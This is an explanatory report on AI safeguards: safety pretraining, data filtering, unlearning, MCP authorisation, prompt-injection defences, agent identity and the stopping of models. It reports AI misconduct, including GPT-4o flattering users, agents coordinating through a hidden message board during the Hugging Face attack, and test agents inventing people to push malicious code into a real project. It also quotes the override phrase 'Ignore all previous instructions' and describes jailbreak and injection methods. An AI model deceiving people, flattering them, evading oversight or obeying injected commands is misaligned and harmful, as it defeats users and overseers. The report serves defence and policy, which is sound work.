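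Courts can assign liability without being able to read a model's reasoning. They already infer people's intent from conduct, and they can hold a company strictly liable, which means that it pays for the harm whether or not anyone was at fault. Strict liability could compensate the victim, but a regulator still wouldn't know what went wrong or whether other copies of the model have the same problem. Reasoning text could help answer those questions, but it can be incomplete, so a court should treat it as evidence to check against the agent's actions.

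Liability can discourage developers from making an agent's reasoning readable, just as it discourages them from keeping logs, and hiding the reasoning may also make the system more efficient. Legislators could counter this by having courts presume, unless the developer proves otherwise, that it was at fault if it chose a design that left no readable record of the reasoning. They would have to define "readable" for courts, which is difficult while researchers still rely on other AI models to score readability.

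## Safeguards trained into a model early or late

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after pretraining, when it has already learned much of what they want it to withhold. They do this by fine-tuning, or training the model further on a much smaller set of examples. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a retrofit, like the attempts to secure internet routing.

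Some researchers, like Anderson in 1972, expect security added late to leave gaps. The gaps are large in a language model because it accepts any text as input, and no set of training examples can cover every possible input. A model that refuses a request in English may answer the same request in another language or in a simple code. For 22 months, users could get OpenAI's models to drop an operator's instructions by typing "Ignore all previous instructions".

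The comparison with routing fits only in part, because thousands of networks have to act before routes are secure, while a developer can retrain its own model alone. Memory safety, which Williams-King and colleagues also discuss, is a closer match. Refusal training makes dangerous knowledge harder to reach without removing it, much as a canary makes an error in a C program harder to exploit without correcting it. But the paper offers analogies rather than experiments, so it can't show whether starting earlier would work better, a question other researchers have tested directly.

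### When to start during pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each. To make safety material, they rewrote some harmful web pages as passages that kept the facts but explained the danger, and the worst pages as conversations in which the model refuses a request. In one version of the experiment, they also scattered a warning tag through harmful text so that the model learned to predict the tag in such text.

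One model trained on this material from the start, others began training on it after 20% or 60% of their training, and one never did. Each model trained only on safe text until the material was added.

The researchers mainly measured how often a model went along with harmful requests. They tested this straight after pretraining, after ordinary post-training, and after fine-tuning on harmless school maths problems, which can still weaken refusals.

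| Test | Start that gave the safest model |
|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% |
| After fine-tuning on maths | About 20% |
| Any of these, with the warning tag in use | 0% |
| Prompts optimised to defeat refusals, with the warning tag in use | 20% or 60% |

The model trained without the safety material was the least safe immediately after pretraining, even though its pretraining data contained only safe text. Removing harmful text from the training data doesn't teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

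An early start worked best when the software used the warning tag. The software wrote several continuations at once and dropped those in which the model was most likely to produce the tag next. Models trained with the tag from the beginning had the most practice at predicting it. Probes also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in models that started early, which could help with monitors that a developer adds later. An early start didn't make the models less capable. Average scores on seven general tests ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model with the earliest start scored highest.

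Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a grasp of language and of the world before it can learn from lessons about harm. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their models also differed in how much safety material they were trained on. The model that started earliest trained on the mixture containing this material for all 600 billion tokens, while the one that started 60% of the way through did so for only 240 billion. Quantity alone can't explain the results, though, because safety didn't rise or fall steadily with the amount.

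In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a similar pattern while holding the number of safety steps constant. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and interrupted pretraining at intervals to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The later they began, the more fine-tuning it took to undo the effect. But the advantage of starting late shrank as the models grew. At 521 million weights, starting at the beginning of pretraining gave about 85% as much resistance as starting 60% of the way through, and did less damage to performance in biology and in general.

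These results complicate the rule that earlier is better, but they don't support waiting until the model is finished, because every start time tested fell within pretraining. A developer who wants to begin 20% of the way through must also arrange, before training starts, to keep harmful text out of the first 20%. If the trend in Glarou and Jaggi's models continues, the best start time for a frontier model may be close to the beginning.

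The order of the training data can also help when a safeguard is added later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a study in which a model learned one task before another and stored the two in separable parts, which made later refusal training more precise.

### Three ways to deal with dangerous knowledge

A developer may not want a model to know certain things at all, such as how to make a biological weapon. The developer can filter them out of the pretraining data, or confine them during training to a part of the network that is deleted before release. It can also try to remove them from the finished model, which researchers call unlearning.

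*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering on knowledge related to biological threats. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a confinement method called selective gradient masking on ordinary biology and compared it with unlearning. The first column below comes from *Deep Ignorance*, and the model-size and fine-tuning figures in the other two come from *Beyond Data Filtering*.

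| | Filtering | Gradient masking | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 6.9 billion weights | 254 million | 254 million |
| Fine-tuning it withstood | About 300 million tokens, where the test ended | 92 million tokens | 13 million tokens |
| Cost to general ability | None observed | Like losing 5–6% of the training compute | From almost none to collapse, depending on the method |
| If the prompt supplies the information | The model can use it | The model can probably use it | One related method blocks it |

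The results in the first column come from a different model and test than those in the other two. When Shilov and colleagues filtered their own data, the safeguard withstood 85 to 92 million tokens, about as many as with masking.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues drew up a list of technical terms and searched hundreds of millions of documents for them. In the stricter version of their filter, they removed any document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. In the milder version, they used a small AI model to check some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

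They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning on texts related to biological threats as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid one such safeguard, but taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove a late safeguard without meaning to.

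Filtering training data seems to work better for facts than for habits. O'Brien and colleagues point out that other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or too obliging without having read any particular document. That would also explain why the model Sam and colleagues trained only on safe text did so badly.

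Filters also remove harmless documents. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the filter from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it removes are hazardous. A filter that removes whole documents can also miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless document. Models can learn from such fragments, as when an early OpenAI model picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

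In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens, again using medicine as the stand-in. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was as weak at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents only weakened a model to the level of an unfiltered one trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. Both kinds of filter worked better on larger models. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, which counters a common worry that a model can't learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows nothing about.

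Text about medicine and biology is fairly easy to recognise. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists harder cases, such as hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It also raises the possibility that a model could work out something dangerous from individually harmless documents, which no filter would prevent.

### Confining knowledge to a part that can be deleted

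*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea behind gradient masking. At each step of training, the software calculates a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each weight so that the model predicts the text better. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small share of the weights in every layer for the dangerous subject. When a text is labelled "dangerous", the software cancels the adjustments to all the other weights, so only the reserved weights learn from it. For some of the safe text, it switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

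The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on Spanish and English. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, all of which a filter would have let through. Outside the reserved part, the model learned only as much Spanish as it normally would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

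*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design on models of up to 5 billion weights, with a separate removable module for each sensitive subject. When every text was labeled, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training data. In a smaller model with half the labels missing, deletion worked much better. Without its modules, that model did only as well on the sensitive subjects as a normal model trained with 60% of the computing power, while a filtered model did as well as one trained with 85%.

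Separate modules would also let a developer give virology knowledge to virologists without giving it to everyone. One training run with four modules gives 16 combinations, whereas filtering would need a new run for each. But Roland and colleagues tested resistance with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, and they don't know whether post-training would weaken the separation between modules. They also think developers may find the method too complicated to use.

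### Removing knowledge from a finished model

RMU, the unlearning method in the table, fine-tunes the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces meaningless activations, while other text produces the usual ones. Right after this fine-tuning, the model answers questions on the subject badly, but it relearns the subject quickly.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* why good test results can mislead. They trained a small model that knew English and Korean to give almost exactly the same outputs as a model that had never seen Korean. When both models were then trained on Korean, the first learned it much faster, so traces of Korean must have survived in its weights despite the matching outputs.

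Lee and colleagues then trained a new model, starting from random weights, on the outputs of the model that had never seen Korean. The new model learned Korean as slowly as its teacher did. They also applied unlearning to a model and trained a new one on its outputs. The new model's weights contained only what it had learned from those outputs, and it resisted relearning far better than the original did, in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

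Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. The model is unchanged when α is 0 and starts from scratch when both are 1. A higher α makes the removal more durable, but the repair takes more computing power. The most thorough version of the method matched filtering with 60–80% of the computing power that retraining takes, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the data. On a real model with 2 billion weights, the method lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 5%. Lee and colleagues think a longer repair would have reduced the drop. Many developers already train small models on the outputs of large ones to save money, and unlearning first would add little to their costs.

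Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead moved dangerous knowledge into parts of the model that could be deleted. Many recent models contain hundreds of small sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues added new experts to finished models, trained them to take over the dangerous subject, and then deleted them. On Qwen3.5, with 35 billion weights, this lowered the score on questions about biological threats from 83.2% to 62.9%. Much of the knowledge was still in the rest of the model, so they applied a light round of RMU to what was left, which lowered the score to 32.4%, not far above guessing. The two steps together lowered the MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%, mostly in biology and health.

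The removal reportedly lasted through 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, with the score rising only to 42.8%. After RMU alone, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. However, the 42.8% came from fine-tuning the model with the extra experts still attached and deleting them afterwards, which only the developer can do. Fine-tuning the model without those experts, as anyone who downloaded it would have to, raised the score to 63.0%. About 80% of the original reduction remained in the first case and 40% in the second, compared with 13% for RMU. The method improves on unlearning, but it is much less durable when outsiders fine-tune the model than the main result suggests. The fine-tuning data also left out the life sciences, so the test doesn't show how well the removal would withstand a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge.

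### When the prompt supplies what the model lacks

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if the fact is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, then tested their own models on the questions with and without the summaries. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models trained with gradient masking.

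Circuit breaking, a safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues applied after pretraining, helped here. It scrambles the model's processing of a chosen subject, even when the prompt contains text about it. It worked well with filtering, because filtering withstands fine-tuning and circuit breaking limits what the model can do with a document. But every combination failed when the researchers fine-tuned a model and also gave it the summary.

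O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can give a model a search tool could also search for the information without it, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring if the hard part is understanding a paper rather than finding it. For a hosted model, the weakness could even be useful, because the developer could filter the training data for everyone and give approved researchers a database that supplies the missing knowledge.

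### Why durability matters most for open weights

A developer can change or withdraw a model on its own servers, but it can't patch weights that other people have downloaded. Those people can remove any filter that came with the model and fine-tune the weights in private, and their copies will still work after the developer publishes a corrected version.

A safeguard for an open-weight model therefore has to be in place before the weights are published. Until then, a developer that did not filter its training data can still apply unlearning to the model and train a new one on its outputs, though this takes extra compute. After publication, even a much better method would protect only models released later.

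The developer also has to decide in advance how much resistance is enough, and the figures are hard to interpret. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, with about a billion weights, suppression during pretraining raised the fine-tuning needed to undo the safeguard about twentyfold, from 0.10 million tokens with filtering alone to 2.09 million. The higher figure is still only about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining, and in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, filtering alone withstood at least 85 million tokens of fine-tuning.

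Much of this gap probably comes from the tests. Glarou and Jaggi counted a safeguard as undone when the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The unfiltered model was trained on educational web pages, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning the style of the papers. Before relying on such a figure, a developer should measure whether people could do anything dangerous with the model, which is harder than measuring how well it predicts text.

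O'Brien and colleagues concede that even 300 million tokens is not very much. Anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can continue for thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers expect good data to be the real obstacle, since the harmless test material they used and its companion sets cost more than $200,000 to produce. That obstacle would shrink if somebody leaked a suitable collection, and the developer could do nothing about copies of the model already in circulation. A developer that doubts its safeguards can keep a model on its own servers for a year before publishing the weights, but it can't withdraw them after publication.

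## Permissions and identity for AI agents

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model doesn't stop an agent from misusing a connected email account or database. The agent's permissions determine what it can do there, and ordinary software outside the model checks them. But an agent's request often passes through several organisations' systems, and each system can check only the information it receives.

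### What happens when an agent uses a tool

When a user asks an agent to move Tuesday's meeting, the application they are typing into, called the host, has already given the model a list of tools with a short description of each. The model writes text that names a calendar tool and the new time. The host reads that text and either goes ahead, refuses or asks the user. If it goes ahead, it sends the request to a server, the program that offers the tool, and the server contacts the calendar company. The result comes back as text, which the model reads before its next step.

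The tool's server also needs evidence that the user agreed to this. Under OAuth, a standard that websites have long used, the user logs in to the calendar company in a browser and approves what the agent may do. The company's authorisation server then issues a credential, a string of characters that works for a limited time and purpose, so the agent never needs the password. The host sends the credential with each request, and the tool's server checks who issued it, whether it has expired and whether it covers the action.

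Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* notes that these parties may belong to different organisations, which makes it hard to decide where to put a check or a record. The host can identify what the user asked for, and the tool's server can identify which action it carried out. The calendar company may see only a valid credential, and can't tell whether a person or an agent chose the new time. A company with many servers can also put a gateway in front of all of them. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, recommends this for anyone with more than a handful of servers, because the quality of the checks inside each server depends on that server's developer.

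### How MCP acquired permission checks

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives these requests a common format, so a developer can write one server that works with every agent. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) found about 177,000 tools by searching online repositories. That figure and the count of 70,000 potential servers by February 2026 may therefore include programs that hardly anyone runs.

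The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no authorisation rules. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, trace this to MCP's origins as a way to connect tools on the user's own computer. In March 2025 the maintainers added rules based on OAuth. Zhou and colleagues call these rules mandatory and Bucknall and colleagues call them optional. Each description is partly right, because a server didn't have to check credentials, but a remote server that did was supposed to use OAuth. In June 2025 the maintainers began to require credentials that name the server they are for. Without that requirement, a dishonest server could take a credential it received and use it elsewhere.

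OAuth normally expects a developer to register an application with each service in advance. Developers couldn't do this by hand for every pairing of agent and server, so MCP relied on Dynamic Client Registration, which lets any program register itself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) criticises this method for creating large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable developer or organisation.

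Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live servers on the public internet, and 40.55% of them let anyone use their tools without a credential. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one that a company had meant for internal use exposed more than 5,000 of the company's records. They then tested 119 servers that used automatic registration. All had at least one flaw, and 115 (96.6%) had one in the registration itself. The tested servers were only about a tenth of those that advertised automatic registration, and the researchers had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls. Those may well be safer, so the true share of flawed servers could be lower.

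In November 2025 the maintainers adopted a replacement called Client ID Metadata Documents. A developer publishes a short description of a program at a web address, which becomes the program's identifier. A server fetches the description over HTTPS, which at least identifies the responsible domain. The method could start quickly because web certificates already existed. But a server that keeps automatic registration for compatibility still admits anonymous programs.

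The Model Context Protocol project's July 2026 release deprecated automatic registration, so it still works but new software shouldn't use it. The release also forbids a program from reusing credentials from one authorisation server at another. Under a new policy, deprecated features stay in the protocol for at least twelve months. The project's November roadmap schedules the next releases for March and September 2027, so September is the earliest regular release that could remove automatic registration. By then the replacement will have been available for 22 months, and servers that never upgrade can keep the flawed method even longer.

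July's release also improved record-keeping. According to the Model Context Protocol project's list of changes, the release describes a standard way for requests to carry a tracing number, which lets investigators match one party's log with another's. It also requires remote requests to name the tool in a header, where a gateway can read it without opening the message. Rules for tamper-evident records of what each tool call did, and on whose authority, are still on the project's security group's agenda.

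### The dispute over local servers

An MCP server can run remotely or on the user's computer. To start a local server, the host reads a command from a configuration file and passes it to the operating system. In April 2026 the security company OX Security disclosed that MCP's official libraries do this without checking the command, so anyone who can alter the configuration can run any program. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the company's researchers ran commands on six live platforms. The researchers wanted the libraries to launch only servers described in a verified manifest, or only commands on an approved list.

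Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) relies on a trustworthy configuration, which the host's developer is responsible for protecting. The MCP project's security policy adds that a malicious local server can already run code once someone starts it. ARMO, another security vendor, points out that code editors and other developer tools have run commands from project files for years.

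Anthropic is right that a file for launching programs has to be able to launch programs. But OX found many applications that let untrusted input reach the file, and a safer default in a few official libraries would protect more people than asking every application's developer to be careful. However, the manifest rule would stop every existing local server from starting until its developer published a manifest, as Bucknall and colleagues explain. The maintainers could reduce this disruption by applying the rule to new projects first and giving old ones a year to comply.

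Someone competent would still have to verify a manifest. OX got a test entry with malicious features into 9 of the 11 server directories it tried. An initial check also misses later changes. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that behaved well for 15 versions and then began secretly copying users' messages to an outsider.

### The argument that MCP is building up a security debt

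Bucknall and colleagues argue that security will become increasingly expensive to add to agent protocols if developers neglect it now. Their argument has four main premises:

1. The internet's protocols spread before they were secure, and secure versions then spread slowly even though the technology worked.
2. The delays came from practical costs, such as staying compatible with old systems, and from economic ones, such as paying for a protection that helps only once others have it.
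3. Internet and agent protocols both become more useful as more people adopt them, so moving everyone to a safer version is a coordination problem.
4. MCP is spreading much faster than the internet did and still lacks important security features.

The paper claims only that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP exist, not that it has measured one. It also acknowledges that companies developed agent protocols in months, while publicly funded researchers spent decades on internet protocols. Developers keep updating the models, so the weaknesses that a protocol has to cope with may change within months, for better or worse.

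The third premise holds better for some security features than for others. MCP as a whole benefits from having many users, but a server that starts checking credentials protects its own users immediately, even without wide adoption, as a website does when it turns on HTTPS. Agent identities need wide adoption, as signed internet routes do, so the argument is much stronger for identity than for access control.

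MCP also has potential gatekeepers. TechInformed lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code among the products that support it. If their makers refused to connect to remote servers that handle private data without authentication, most developers would have to add it. Servers that provide only public information, such as weather reports, don't need it. An immediate refusal would break too much because 40% of live servers lack authentication, so warnings would probably have to come first, as they did in browsers. The makers have less power over local servers and hosts that people write themselves.

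MCP still seems fairly easy to change. July's release removed the opening exchange that every connection used to need, and the four main official libraries supported the new version the same day. Those libraries have close to half a billion downloads a month, though a download doesn't mean that anyone has upgraded a working server. Bucknall and colleagues say we should expect agent protocols to face difficulties at least as great as the internet's. That seems too pessimistic for features that a few host makers and library maintainers can impose.

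Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Eight companies hold the foundation's top tier of membership, the most its charter allows. MCP's two lead maintainers have lifetime appointments, and the community has no procedure for removing them. At the internet's main standards body, by contrast, randomly chosen participants select much of the leadership. Bucknall and colleagues don't allege any abuse, and they concede that concentrated control might help security. It could also let the companies block a protection that would hurt their business.

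### Instructions and data in the same text

Even perfect credentials don't prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page acts as a command to the agent. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but the model processes all the tokens in the same way, and only its training inclines it to follow some as instructions and treat others as information. An injected command can therefore lead the agent to make a harmful request with a valid credential, and the server has no basis for refusing it.

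Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists the failure to separate input from instructions as a separate threat. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) says that authentication and authorisation remain necessary but don't adequately address the new risks of agents. Narrow permissions limit the damage. For example, an agent with read-only access to a mailbox can't delete anything in it. They help less when the task needs broad access.

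An AI agent's input doesn't mark which words have authority, much as a C pointer doesn't carry the bounds of its data. One remedy that can be added late is to train the model to infer which words have authority. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above text from tools. Some training examples contained conflicting instructions, where the right response was to ignore the lower-ranked one. Resistance to attempts to extract the developer's hidden instructions improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%. The model also refused some harmless requests.

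Training of this kind has improved since. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser tests succeeded about 1% of the time, and still called that a meaningful risk. Defences tend to do worse against attackers who study them. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including training methods and filters. Their attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

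Another approach is to mark every token so that the model doesn't have to guess where it came from. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Tong Wu and colleagues (2024) add a second list that depends on the token's role:

input to the model = numbers for the token + numbers for its role

The software labels each piece of text as "developer", "user" or "data", so the text can't change its own label. This raised accuracy under attack by up to about 16 percentage points on one benchmark and 19 on another, without reducing the model's ability to follow ordinary instructions. A later design called ASIDE rotates the numbers that represent data tokens by a right angle, turning each pair (x, y) into (−y, x), so the same word is represented differently as data than as an instruction. Developers can add either design to a finished model, but they have to fine-tune it afterwards so that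 it learns to use the labels or rotations. Neither design guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in data, because what it obeys still depends on the model itself.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, takes the choice of actions away from the model that reads untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a document to the address in yesterday's meeting notes. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the notes, extract the address and send the document. A second model reads the notes and fills in the address, but it has no tools and can't add steps to the program. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

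That tracking matters because the notes could still supply the wrong address. Before sending the document, the software checks a rule, which might require any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source to already have permission to read it. If the recipient lacks permission, the software stops and asks the user. The protection doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack.

On AgentDojo, a set of tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging accounts, CaMeL completed 77% with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The guarantee covers only actions that the rules forbid, so somebody has to write good rules. Users who receive too many approval requests may approve everything, and a hostile document can still make a summary false. CaMeL suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request. It is harder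 to use when an agent has to read something before its next step can be chosen, as programming agents constantly do.

CaMeL works with ordinary models, so developers can add it after pretraining. But a developer has to organise the whole agent around it and write rules for every tool, which is much easier in a new product. A protocol could help by carrying labels that show where data came from and how sensitive it is. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had labels since March 2025 for whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it, according to the project's changelog. However, the tool's developer supplies these labels, so a host can't rely on them when it doesn't trust the server.

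### Identifiers and revocable credentials

Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is still designed for a user who is present, with a browser, to approve access. According to the project's August 2026 roadmap, more and more requests come from agents that work while the user is away or pass part of a job to other agents. Many of these agents rely on pasted keys and long-lived credentials, so a server may be unable to tell an agent from its user. Several proposals would change this, but most need other parties to cooperate.

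| Proposal | What it adds | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Signed web requests | Evidence of who operates the agent | Websites that check the signatures |
| Delegated credentials | A record of both the agent and the user, with narrower rights for helper agents | Authorisation servers that issue them and tool servers that accept them |
| Proof of possession | A stolen credential is useless without a matching secret key | Support in both the host and the server |
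| Employer-managed access | One place to grant or withdraw employees' access | Support from the employer's login provider, the host and each server |
| Fast revocation | A way to cut off a misbehaving agent | Servers that check for cancellation or accept only short-lived credentials |

Employer-managed access is the furthest along. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced that MCP's version was stable in June. Its adopters include Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta, which provides company logins. Employees can reach all their approved servers with a single login, so companies have a reason to adopt it even if they care little about security. The single login also makes its provider a gatekeeper. This approach doesn't help people who use agents at home.

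Revocation depends heavily on how long credentials last. Many servers check a credential's signature and expiry date without asking the issuer whether it is still valid. In that case,

longest misuse = time to notice + time left on the credential

If an agent makes one request a second, a credential with eight hours left allows 28,800 more requests after somebody notices a problem, compared with 300 for one with five minutes left. Short lifetimes therefore let a cancellation take effect quickly without the server contacting the issuer on every request, but they don't reduce the time it takes to notice the problem. When an agent delegates work, cancelling its credential should also cancel those it has passed to its helpers. If several companies issued the helpers' credentials, each company has to receive and act on the cancellation.

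The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to look for common rules. In January 2026 it asked for information about the security of AI agents, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. A NIST concept paper by Harold Booth, Bill Fisher and colleagues proposes a project on how organisations could identify agents and control their access, using existing identity standards where possible. NIST can help companies agree on a method, but it can't make them use it. Government buyers could do more by requiring it in contracts. MCP's working group on agent identity was still forming in November 2026.

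An identifier also doesn't show that an agent is honest, just as a signed phone call doesn't show that the caller is honest. It mainly helps others know whom to contact or block. It can name the operator, who keeps a private record of whose agent it was, since naming the user to every website would make tracking easy. If the model that sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police had carried such an identifier, the police could have traced the tip to Anthropic or refused it automatically, but only if their web form checked for one.

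## Stopping, restricting and recalling AI systems

Cancelling an agent's credentials for a service cuts it off from that service, but the model keeps running and may have other tools. Stopping the agent completely requires withdrawing access to the model, shutting down the agent's environment, or switching off the chips. Developers can add most of these controls late. The main exceptions are controls that need a new circuit in the chip, and whether the model complies when told to stop, which depends on its training.

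### Withdrawing a hosted model

Every request to a hosted model goes through servers its developer controls, so the developer can withdraw the model by refusing requests. It can do this years after release, without changing the weights or its customers' software. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Restoring the previous version took about 24 hours because engineers worked gradually to keep the service stable.

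That withdrawal was easy because users still had a working chatbot. People object more when they depend on a particular model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many users complained that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. If a hospital had built its appointment system around one model, withdrawing that model could cut off a service that patients need. The developer would hesitate to do so, much as Congress hesitated to shut down railways that had missed the train-control deadline. The hospital can reduce this danger by testing its software with a second model in advance.

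A developer can also limit who gets access to a model. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Anthropic called its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding serious software flaws. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

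None of this affects copies on other people's computers, whether they downloaded published weights or stole secret ones. Even if no copy leaks, other developers catch up. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Withdrawing a model because of its hacking ability may therefore delay the spread of that ability by only about half a year, though software makers can fix many flaws in that time.

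### Stopping research jobs within 35 seconds

Developers also need to stop models they haven't released. Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

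OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch of the same name, which the company had built by November for such pauses. A model can't write anything without the inference engine, the software that runs it. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room, and the inference engine refuses the job's next request, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report. Stopping a job can take 35 seconds because the engine relies on a stored copy of recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the engine refuses all requests.

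OpenAI could add this switch to a working system because every job already needed the inference engine. The switch covers all research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. Refusing everything during a fault is a sensible default in research, where an outage mostly wastes time and money, but it would be a poor one for a model that helps run an emergency ward. OpenAI's public services have a separate procedure for taking a model down.

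Cutting off the model's output doesn't stop a program that the model has already started. It can also leave a task half done. If an agent is moving customer records between databases, stopping it midway may leave some records in neither. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar that halts them "in a safe state", though not before December 2027. Adding a stop button is easy, but making sure there is always a safe state to stop in can mean redesigning how the agent works. The agent moving customer records, for example, would have to leave the old database intact until the new one was complete.

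The last 35 seconds also matter less than the time before them. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system picking up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the job if they couldn't. If everybody meets these targets,

longest delay = 30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds

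An agent that takes one action a second could take 3,600 actions before the decision to stop it and 35 more afterwards. 凤凰网 adds that the monitoring system can pause a job directly, which would avoid most of the delay. But it can do so only if it detects the problem. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack had used their message board for months without OpenAI's staff knowing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that companies locked their systems down quickly after the summer's incidents but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace. The delays above support that argument.

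### Nine weeks to secure a test environment

A sandbox limits what an agent can do even when nobody has noticed a problem. The agent usually runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from real ones, with network rules that determine which outside addresses it can contact. A developer can also add approval steps, where software holds an action until a person agrees to it.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing seven models on a hacking challenge, in 122 runs on simulated networks. It had given the agents open internet access, to give them the same tools as a human attacker, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. The institute's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source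 project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

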